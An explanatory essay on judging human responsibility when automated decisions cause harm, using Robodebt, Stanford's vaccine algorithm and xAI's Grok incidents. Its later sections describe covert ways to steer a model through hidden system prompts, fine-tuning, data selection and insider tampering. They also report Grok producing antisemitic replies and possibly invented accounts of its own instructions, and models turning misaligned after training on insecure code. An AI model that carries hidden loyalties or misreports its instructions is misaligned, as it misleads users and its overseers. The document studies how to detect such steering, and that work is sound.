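# Is AI a scapegoat for human decisions? How to judge who is responsible when an automated decision does harm

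## What the argument claims

Public bodies and companies use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. In several countries, computers now do much of the work of deciding student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Some of these systems apply rules that officials wrote down. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples. Machine learning is most of what people now mean by artificial intelligence (AI). When such a decision does harm, someone has to work out who is responsible. A common argument is that AI systems do what people make them do, that the main near-term danger is therefore people manipulating the outputs for their own ends, and that saying "the AI did it" lets those people escape blame.

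In a hypothetical case, an agency refuses a woman's application for a housing benefit. When she calls to ask why, the caseworker tells her that the system decided and that he cannot change the result.

Three claims could apply here. The control claim is that people determine an AI system's outputs by how they build, configure and use it. In her case, somebody at the agency chose the income limit, and somebody typed in her earnings. The scapegoat claim is that people shift responsibility for their own decisions onto the system, as the agency may be doing through its caseworker. The priority claim is that human manipulation of AI, rather than the system's own behaviour, is the main near-term risk. Her case can illustrate this last claim but can't prove or disprove it, because the claim is about harms from AI as a whole.

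Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose staff set the income limit too low by mistake, and the head of benefits publicly admits the error, explains how it happened and reverses the refusal. People determined the output, but nobody used the software to avoid blame. If most harm from automated decisions results from carelessness like this, the priority claim is also false, because carelessness is not manipulation.

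In a different version of the case, a machine-learning model marks eligible tenants as ineligible because it has picked up a pattern that nobody at the agency or its supplier chose or foresaw. Managers discover this in March and leave the model running. In June they tell the applicant that the system decided. The control claim fails here because nobody determined the model's pattern in any useful sense, yet the managers have still blamed the system for their own decision to leave it running. If unforeseen behaviour of this sort does more damage than deliberate abuse, the priority claim fails as well.

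The priority claim could also be true on its own. Suppose AI systems occasionally produce outputs that nobody determined, causing small losses, while people who rig the systems do far more damage and admit it when caught. An example would be a manager who altered a postcode field so that tenants on one estate would fail, and who confessed at the first interview.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. In particular, showing that people caused a harm does not show that anyone caused it on purpose.

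A weak version of the control claim can be mistaken for a strong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that computers would do nothing if people did not design, test, install and instruct them. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that people contribute to every output, not that any of them foresaw a particular output or could have prevented it. According to the same entry, people often use technologies in ways their designers did not expect. Andreas Matthias went further in 2004, arguing that learning systems can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility.

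### Four meanings of "responsible"

Much of the confusion in such cases comes from the word "responsible". A person is causally responsible for an event when something she did, or failed to do, is a key part of the explanation. The clerk who typed the applicant's earnings into the wrong field and the software are both causally responsible for the refusal. An assessor can accept this without implying that either is to blame.

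Moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts share at least three conditions: the person had some influence on the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A manager who read the March warning about the model and had the authority to switch it off, but didn't, meets all three. The clerk may not meet them all if the screen gave no sign that the entry was wrong.

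Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its decisions to a forum, which may question, judge and possibly punish the actor. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A claim that someone is accountable is incomplete until it specifies who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. If a legislative committee summons the agency's director, she is accountable to it for the refusals because of her post, even if she had never heard of the model.

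Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. A court might order the agency to compensate the tenant even if no employee did anything wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms with many contributors because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victim to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

An example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart shows how these meanings differ. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer is liable for the lost lives and property without having steered the ship. If the captain drank because of severe clinical anxiety, he still caused the wreck but may have lacked the capacity that moral responsibility requires. Rubel, Castro and Pham use Hart's case in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* to add one more element,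 a person's role. A captain, unlike a passenger, has a duty to anticipate rocks and weather. In the benefit case, the people who run the scheme have the duty to anticipate wrongful refusals.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people most often confuse responsibility with liability. The confusion matters in practice because an agency that pays the tenant a settlement has discharged its liability, but may never have explained to anyone why it left the model running.

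### Where the argument comes from

The best-known slogan behind the scapegoat claim is "A computer can never be held accountable". Its author concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the line to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence for that date is thin. The software developer Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced an image of the page to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose poster said it came from internal IBM training. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. The economist Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability*, also notes that the source is hard to establish.

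The line bases a rule for managers on a claim about computers that philosophers dispute. Critics of machine responsibility say that a computer cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Rubel and colleagues add that resentment and admiration make sense only towards participants in human relationships. Passengers may be glad that an autopilot brought the ship home, for example, but they do not owe it respect. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that people can hold software accountable without calling it responsible, roughly as they do with a dog. They can correct the software or, in the worst case, delete it. That may be a sensible way to treat faulty software, but it does not give the tenant the reasons they want. Johnson also objects that it draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the system.

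Before any question of blame comes up, the tenant also loses the chance to tell a human official about circumstances that no form anticipated. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out, in discussing loan applications, that a computer can process only the kinds of data its designers equipped it to receive.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the fullest early statement of the worry in 1996. She started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and identified four barriers to establishing this when computers are involved. In 2022, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applied the four barriers to machine learning.

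The problem of many hands makes the cause of a harm hard to find. Firms build software in teams, on top of other firms' software, and run it on hardware that can fail, so often no one person made the decision that mattered. Machine learning adds more groups to the process. One frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, a third monitors it in use, and any of them may start from a model that a different company trained for general purposes. But Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical problem.

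When developers call errors "bugs" and present them as a natural hazard of programming, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. This excuse is more plausible now than it was in 1996, since a statistical model always makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can say they expected some misses when it fails to detect a tumour, and they can still blame a bug if its accuracy drops well below 94 per cent.

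Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. With machine learning, the excuse is often mathematical. Developers point to a known error rate as if it were a property of nature, although people decided that the rate was good enough. Or they point to chance, because shuffling the order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently. A developer can also switch between the two excuses, saying "bug" when the victim rejects "the model performs to specification" and returning to the specification when the victim rejects "bug".

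Ownership without liability lets the owner of a system be to blame for harm without facing the consequences. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability in the licence terms. Suppliers of machine-learning systems also invoke trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, who might have found the cause of the harm.

Cooper and colleagues attribute the barriers to the way organisations produce and adopt software, not to anything inherent in computers. They give an example of one barrier weakening. Many researchers traced discriminatory outputs to biased training data and began building methods to correct the discrimination, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable feature of statistical models.

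### Blame can move up, down or sideways

Blame can also fall on a junior person instead of the machine. Cooper and colleagues mention manufacturers who cover for an unclear or misleading interface by accusing a user of misusing the product. The anthropologist Elish (2019) named the wider pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the technology keeps its reputation when the nearest operator takes the blame.

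Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Unlike an ordinary scapegoat, a crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. The design of the system leaves a person nominally in charge with too little information or authority to act well, and when something goes wrong, that person's mistake is the easiest one to see. Elish does not claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. According to an essay on the website AIhub, she leaves out that the same operators quietly correct errors every day and the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability.

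The caseworker on the telephone is an obvious person to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that automation in public administration has moved discretion from front-line officials towards the managers and computer experts who turn law into algorithms. If the agency disciplines the caseworker for failing to catch the refusal, when his screen showed a result he had no power to alter, it still hasn't held the people who made the decision responsible.

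Agency laundering names what those people may be doing. Rubel and colleagues, writing in 2019, use the term for obscuring one's responsibility for a decision by inserting a process and crediting the decision to it. Their definition has five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She gives a process, another person or some other entity a causal part in those decisions.
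3. She credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how much of the outcome she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events that are her responsibility.

Their own example involves no computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition, then tells the protesters that the committee decided. A second head expects the same vote but appoints the committee because she believes in departmental democracy. The second head meets the first three conditions and perhaps the fourth, but not the fifth, because she has to account only for the appointment and can do so honestly.

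The comparison matters for automated decisions because delegating to software is not in itself suspicious. A benefits director launders her agency if she picks an income limit to cut spending, knowing which tenants it will exclude, and then presents the refusals as the neutral output of a system. She does not if she publishes her reasons for the limit and takes questions about it, even if the software and the refusals are identical. Agency can be laundered even when the decision is right, as the department's decision to drop the subject may have been. The third condition is especially important in practice because suppliers often sell these systems as a cure for human bias. According to the Blog of the APA, that claim is frequently false, because the historical data behind a system may record the biased decisions of earlier officials.

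### The questions an assessor must answer

Settling the priority claim requires evidence about many cases. To judge a single case, an investigator asks six questions, and their order matters. An investigator who starts with liability may look no further than whoever can pay, while starting with the last person to handle the file may end the inquiry at the caseworker.

1. Which human choices produced the output? In the benefit case these include the income limit, the data, the purchase of the software and the decision to keep it running.
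2. Did anyone steer the output, by deliberately changing the data, training or instructions to serve a purpose of their own?
3. If a person had to approve the output, did that person have the information, time and authority to refuse?
4. Did the system go beyond its instructions, and if it did, does anyone still meet the conditions of moral responsibility for the result?
5. Who has moved the blame, and onto what or whom?
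6. Who is liable in law, and to whom?

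## Tracing the human choices behind an output

When a caseworker tells a tenant that the system refused them, an investigator needs a way to trace the refusal to named people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers one for machine-learning systems. Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, divides a system's life into five layers: the objective, training and alignment, deployment, the user's instructions, and care after deployment. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every layer. His article, published in PNAS, is an argument about American lawsuits, not an experiment, and he discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. An investigator can use the layers without accepting his legal conclusions, because documents can confirm or refute claims about what people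 chose at each one.

### What people choose at each layer

The objective is the goal that developers give a system before it learns anything. They write it as a formula, called an objective function, which scores the system's attempts, and training adjusts the system to improve its score. Developers choose the formula, sometimes together with investors, and a poor choice can distort every later output. Hilbert gives the example of an American algorithm for deciding which patients get extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a substitute for how sick patients were. Black patients then had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access to care, although the designers had no malicious purpose.

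During training and alignment, the developer selects the examples the system learns from and then corrects its behaviour. Chatbot developers commonly have people rate answers and reward the model for the kind the raters prefer. Two models with similar objectives can therefore behave very differently. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. OpenAI's models rose from 8 per cent for GPT-4o to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77 per cent for GPT-5.4. He concludes that such scores reflect commercial choices, not technical limits. The fall is good evidence for this, since the company had already shown it could do better. GPT-4o's low score is weaker evidence, because the company may not have known how to do better at the time.

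The organisation that deploys a system, often not the one that built it, decides whom the system will assess, what standing instructions it receives, what safeguards surround it and what happens after an output. Hilbert describes a chatbot that ran web searches for a user who had written about a school shooting and then asked for a particular high school's map and local gun stores. The designer of the chat interface had cut the chatbot's memory between turns, and nothing flagged the sequence of messages. Hilbert holds that designer more responsible than the developer of the underlying model.

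The user's instructions are whatever someone enters to get a particular output. In the benefit case, the user is the clerk who typed in the tenant's earnings, and a wrong figure could lead to a refusal even if every earlier choice was sound. Chatbot users have more choice in what they enter, and some deliberately word their requests to get around safeguards. Hilbert would then shift responsibility towards the user, unless the safeguards were inadequate.

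Care after deployment means monitoring the system, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. These choices cannot undo the first harmful output, but they affect how many more follow. Hilbert assigns them mainly to users and operators, though he also expects companies to respond to harms that emerge after release. He compares this to the duty of parents to supervise their child once they learn that the child is bullying someone online. The benefit managers' decision to leave the model running from March to June is one of these choices.

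### Which records prove the choices

Hilbert does not list the records that would prove each choice. For the first two layers, *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, points to the objective function, the reward function (the version of the objective function used when a system learns by trial and error) and the fine-tuning dataset (the examples a developer uses to adapt an existing model). Litigants can demand these as evidence of what the makers wanted.

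For the later layers, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals write down the chain of responsibility before they get permission to use a system. The document would name who is responsible for development, integration, local testing, monitoring, incident review and user training, and who has the authority to suspend use. Without such a document, an investigator has to gather the same information from ordinary business records.

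| Layer | What to establish | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the developer set the system to optimise, and who approved it | Objective or reward function, design documents, business case |
| Training and alignment | Which examples and corrections shaped the system | Dataset descriptions, fine-tuning data, guidance for the people who rated outputs, test results |
| Deployment | Who chose the cases, thresholds and safeguards | Contract, settings and their change history, standing instructions, pilot results |
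| User's instructions | What someone entered, and what the screen showed them | Input logs, screenshots, staff guidance |
| Care after deployment | Who learned of errors, when, and what they did | Complaints, appeal decisions, monitoring reports, minutes, emails |

Working backwards from the disputed output is usually easiest. The investigator establishes which version of the system produced it, then asks technical staff to rerun the case, changing one thing at a time, such as the earnings figure, the threshold or the version of the model. If correcting the earnings turns the refusal into an approval, the clerk's entry made a difference. This tests causation, one of three questions Hilbert asks at each layer. He also asks whether the choice is attributable to a particular party, and how large that party's share of responsibility is.

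The test may not single out one person. If several changes would each reverse the result, several people made a difference. A change history identifies the account that altered a setting, but the person who ordered the change may be named only in an email.

### Choosing a threshold

Many systems give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the organisation acts. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. It can run the same model at either of two thresholds.

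| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 180 (90% of 200) | 120 (60% of 200) |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 980 (10% of 9,800) | 98 (1% of 9,800) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% (180 of 1,160) | 55% (120 of 218) |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 60 more frauds but flags 882 more honest people, or 14.7 for each extra fraud caught. The low threshold is therefore better only if missing a fraud is more than 14.7 times as bad as flagging an honest person.

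The model cannot determine M, the harm of missing a fraud, or F, the harm of flagging an honest person. If a flag leads to a five-minute check by a clerk, F is small and the low threshold may be reasonable. If a flag stops a tenant's payments, somebody has to explain why catching one more fraud justifies cutting off nearly fifteen honest people. The official who decides what a flag triggers may work in a different department from the one who sets the threshold, so an investigator should identify both officials.

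A supplier's overall accuracy figure is also not enough to judge the choice of threshold. The low threshold gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases and the high one in 98.2 per cent, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right in 98 per cent. The most useful record is a document in which someone compared the settings and approved one. An agency that kept the supplier's default without asking what effect it would have also made a choice, though a less informed one.

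### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover social security benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview. Robodebt had no training layer because it used fixed rules, which officials had written.

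The Department of Human Services compared the earnings a person had declared with those employers had reported to the tax office. If they differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole financial year. It then recorded a debt for each fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

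Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each, earning A$26,000, and has no work in the other 13. She claims benefits only for the fortnights without work, and correctly declares that she earned nothing in them. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the woman's benefit was A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200. She was entitled to the full A$600. With an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$200, because half of the A$800 above the limit would come off her payment. The software would therefore record an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, so she would be billed A$5,720 when she owed nothing.

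The law based each payment on a person's actual income in that fortnight. Averaging can get the fortnightly figures wrong while leaving the annual total correct, so an auditor who compared only the totals would miss the mistake. Peter Whiteford, a policy scholar who reported to the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year. This was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

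The documents show fairly precisely how the rule was approved. The government wanted to save money, and it expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, human services officials told ministers in a minute that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legal change. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The omission therefore dates to the roughly three weeks between the minute and the proposal.

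The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at human services, had intentionally misled social services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that in 2017 another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

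Officials also made the harm worse by the way they deployed the scheme. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme made recipients disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that the software would average the earnings of most of the rest. By 27 January 2017, it had averaged the earnings of 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

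Some faults were unintended. The software sometimes counted a job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But the department had launched the online version in haste, and officials chose to go ahead without a proper evaluation of the pilot.

The user's input could be misleading evidence in this case. Some recipients confirmed the employer's annual figure on the website because it was correct, but the website did not warn them that the software would average it. An investigator who looked only at the input log would find that the recipient had agreed to the figure used to calculate the debt.

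After launch, officials had repeated chances to stop. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press reported debts that were plainly wrong. Tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging in others. In August 2018, outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that the method was not permissible, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019. It later committed to writing off debts totalling A$1.751 billion and refunding A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Services Australia, the department's successor, now states on its website that "the agency used averaging" to calculate debts, which is more accurate than saying the computer decided.

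The Royal Commission needed a great deal of legal power to establish all this. It issued 180 notices to produce documents and received more than 958,000 documents. Most journalists and tenants cannot compel anyone to hand over a minute or a draft, so their failure to find the person who made a choice is poor evidence that nobody made it.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven doses were for residents, who are doctors in training, although the hospital had about 1,300 residents and fellows working on the front line. The list favoured some higher-ranking doctors with a lower risk of catching the virus from patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical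 Residents* (2020). BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a manager, Tim Morrison, told protesting doctors, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work."

The fault seems to have been easy to understand. Residents told reporters they had lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" for the calculation, according to Talking Points Memo. Somebody had to decide that age and location would count, and how to treat a person without a location. Karen Hao, who reported on the case for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that the algorithm was "not, in fact, that complex". Beam, a specialist quoted by PBS, called it a straightforward set of rules. He suggested the developers could have emailed staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and seen the likely allocation before using the algorithm.

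Some evidence suggests that Stanford's leaders made a choice after the error came to light. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the residents wrote that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on the Tuesday and leaders had decided not to revise the list before its release. This was an allegation by people with a grievance, and emails from those few days could be used to check it. The leaders apologised, then dropped the algorithm and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk, according to a doctor quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. If the residents were right, the leaders' decision that week matters more than the original mistake, because they would have made it knowing who would miss out.

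### Influence is not always intention

Anyone who has the Robodebt rule and a person's earnings can calculate the debt by hand. Nobody can calculate the output of a large learned model this way, and Hilbert compares such a model to a die. The manufacturer of a one-sided die knows the result of every roll, but the manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is in effect a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developers shape the odds through data and training but do not choose the words a particular user receives.

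Hilbert grades responsibility by what people wanted, knew or should have known, using a scale from American criminal law that runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. A company can know how often something happens without being able to predict individual cases. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which by Hilbert's calculation is 630,000 people out of 900 million. ChatGPT did not necessarily make any of them ill, but OpenAI can hardly say it did not foresee such users after publishing the estimate.

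Hilbert also makes the stronger claim that the chain of human intention behind an output weakens but never breaks. He thinks it would break only if a system could replace its own goals with ones that did not derive from earlier human input. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly traces misalignment (a system's pursuit of something other than what people wanted) to human design decisions. It draws on Talos, the Golem and early automata, which are weak evidence about learned models.

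The stronger claim holds only in a loose sense of "intention". The designers of the healthcare algorithm intended it to predict costs, but they did not intend Black patients to lose access to care. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal and a set of tools does not choose every step it takes. Hilbert himself accepts that when a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, an investigator may find the relevant training and deployment choices but be unable to trace the advice to any specific setting.

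An investigator should therefore record separately what each person chose, what they knew at the time and what they could have foreseen. In the version of the benefit case where the model picked up an unforeseen pattern, the investigator might find that the supplier chose the training data, the agency bought the model, and managers read a warning in March and left the model running. All of them influenced the refusal, but only the managers are known to have made their choice after learning of the wrongful refusals. Even that does not prove they wanted the tenant to lose her benefit.

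## Checking whether someone steered the output on purpose

The benefit managers knew about the wrongful refusals, but steering requires more than knowledge. To prove steering, an investigator has to show that a person made a change, that the change altered the outputs, and that the person meant it to serve a purpose of their own. Records and tests are often enough to establish the first two points, but purpose is usually harder to prove.

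Steering can be legitimate. A shop may instruct its chatbot to recommend the shop's own products, and most customers would expect that. Steering becomes a problem when the people who rely on the output don't know about it, or when the person who did it had no authority to do so.

### Ways to steer a model

The quickest way to steer a chatbot is through its system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Users normally cannot see the prompt unless the company publishes it. A change takes effect at once for every user and lasts until someone deletes it. A short instruction can be enough to change the answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues added hidden text to each message sent to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. With neutral text, the model declined to take a side on 76 per cent of the questions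 in a political quiz. With conservative text it declined on 6 per cent, and with liberal text it never declined.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Editing the system prompt doesn't remove a slant added this way, which lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. It is also harder to see, because a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Publishing the full system prompt may reveal nothing about the slant.

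A developer can also steer a model by choosing its training data, for example by leaving out one side of a dispute. This may be the most lasting method, since a company can reuse the same data for later models. Outsiders rarely see the data, and an insider can describe the selection as routine cleaning.

When an operator gives a chatbot a list of topics to refuse, users can see each refusal but not the list. They also can't tell whether the operator banned a topic for safety or to protect someone. An outsider can reconstruct part of the list by asking about similar people or events and noting which ones the chatbot won't discuss. If the list is in the system prompt or a separate filter, the operator can remove it in minutes.

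If a chatbot searches the web, the operator can choose which sources it uses. That choice is just as easy to reverse, and it is partly visible if the chatbot cites its sources, though users won't notice the missing ones.

An investigator should find out who had the access that each method requires. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of tampering with AI models, lists insiders with direct access to training systems and data, and governments that break into networks or recruit such insiders. Someone without inside access might still plant material in public datasets that developers later use.

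### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, including in replies to users who had asked about something else.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the statement, which IT-Online quotes, the company said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated its policies. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, and xAI did not disclose who it was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

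The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing software code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised stricter review of prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

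By xAI's own account, someone steered Grok in May, but outsiders could not check who did it, whether anyone had asked them to, or exactly what they wrote. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real. However, *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions, so Grok's reply is worth investigating but does not prove what the prompt said.

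Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust that month, but the cause of that reply is less clear. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change caused it. American legislators later wrote that xAI had linked the reply to that change.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time outsiders could consult the published prompts. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

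xAI gave a different cause. It said that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that ran before Grok's replies had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The old instructions included "tell it like it is" and a direction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, Dataconomy (2025) reported. xAI removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

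On 12 July Musk added a third explanation. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). If he was right, the model's training also contributed.

These explanations are compatible. An investigator with access to the system could test them by rerunning the posts that Grok answered on 8 July four times: with both sets of instructions, with only the July addition, with only the old instructions, and with neither. If the antisemitic replies appeared only when the old instructions were present, the results would support xAI's account. If the July addition alone produced them, the account would be incomplete. If they appeared with neither, the investigator would look at training.

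Nobody outside xAI could run that test with confidence, because the published prompt was not the only influence on the replies. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators had to ask xAI whether it had followed its normal process for the May and July updates, what new checks it had introduced after May, and whether pre-release testing had shown any warning signs.

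The evidence that someone steered Grok on purpose is stronger for the May incident than for the July one. In May, somebody wrote an instruction about a particular political topic, which is hard to do by accident. In July, people chose to make Grok blunter and less careful about causing offence, but no public evidence shows that anyone wanted it to praise Hitler, so their choice looks more like recklessness than deliberate steering towards antisemitism.

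An owner can influence a model without anyone necessarily intending it. That July, users also found that Grok 4, a new version, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and emerged from the model's knowledge of where it came from. We cannot tell from the outputs alone whether that is true, because a deliberate instruction to follow Musk could have produced the same answers.

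### Telling steering from accident

Outsiders can start by putting the same neutral questions to versions of a system from different dates. Some developers keep older versions available to paying customers. When they don't, the comparison is possible only if someone saved answers before the change, so a journalist who covers a chatbot should save its answers to the same questions every week.

Questions that test for steering need careful wording. *Political Plasticity* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models left-wing or right-wing instructions, asked them the same yes-or-no questions, then reversed the sense of the questions. Without the reversal, a model that had only become more inclined to answer "yes" could look as if it had changed sides. Random variation can also mislead. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues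 chose settings that made answers as repeatable as possible, then checked whether shuffling the answer options changed the results. It mostly didn't, except in the smallest model.

Suppose the owner of a chatbot is campaigning for a cut in fuel duty, and on 1 March a newspaper asks the chatbot 200 neutral questions about fuel duty and 200 about other taxes. The newspaper asks the same questions again on 1 April.

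| Answers that favour | 1 March | 1 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting fuel duty | 52 of 200 (26%) | 134 of 200 (67%) | +41 points |
| Cutting other taxes | 50 of 200 (25%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | +2 points |

With samples of this size, chance alone could easily move either row by up to about 9 points. The second row has therefore barely moved, while the first has moved far more than chance would explain. If the model had simply become keener on low taxes, both rows should have risen. (The margin assumes 200 different questions. Asking 20 questions ten times each would give less information.)

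The result suggests that something specific to fuel duty caused the shift, but it may not have been the owner. Perhaps a government report in March recommended the cut and the chatbot found it online. The newspaper can check by repeating the questions with web search switched off. If the shift remains, it can next check the company's change log. Suppose the log shows that an employee added a line to the system prompt on 18 March, and saved answers shifted the same day. Deleting the line and rerunning the questions would then show whether it caused the shift.

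A line that read "mention the benefits of cutting fuel duty" would be strong evidence of intent, but "be more direct about taxes" would not, even if it had the same effect. The request for approval and messages between the employee and the owner may also show what they expected the line to do.

Extreme outputs are not good evidence of extreme intentions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models only on examples of insecure computer code. The models then produced answers endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans, although the examples the researchers had chosen mentioned neither.

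If a company has published its prompt, an outsider with developer access can also give that prompt to the same model and see whether it reproduces the disputed answers. If it doesn't, an unpublished instruction, a different version or a filter may be responsible. xAI's account of what happened in July describes a hidden influence of this kind. The check can therefore show that the published prompt doesn't fully explain the answers, but a match doesn't prove that the company published everything.

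Insiders can fill some of these gaps, since they may know why a colleague made a change and who asked for it. Their testimony needs checking too, because an employee whom the company has blamed for an unauthorised change has a reason to say that a manager ordered it, and the manager has a reason to deny it. The best way to choose between their accounts is to check them against dates in the log and messages from the time.

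### Whether a slanted model changes minds

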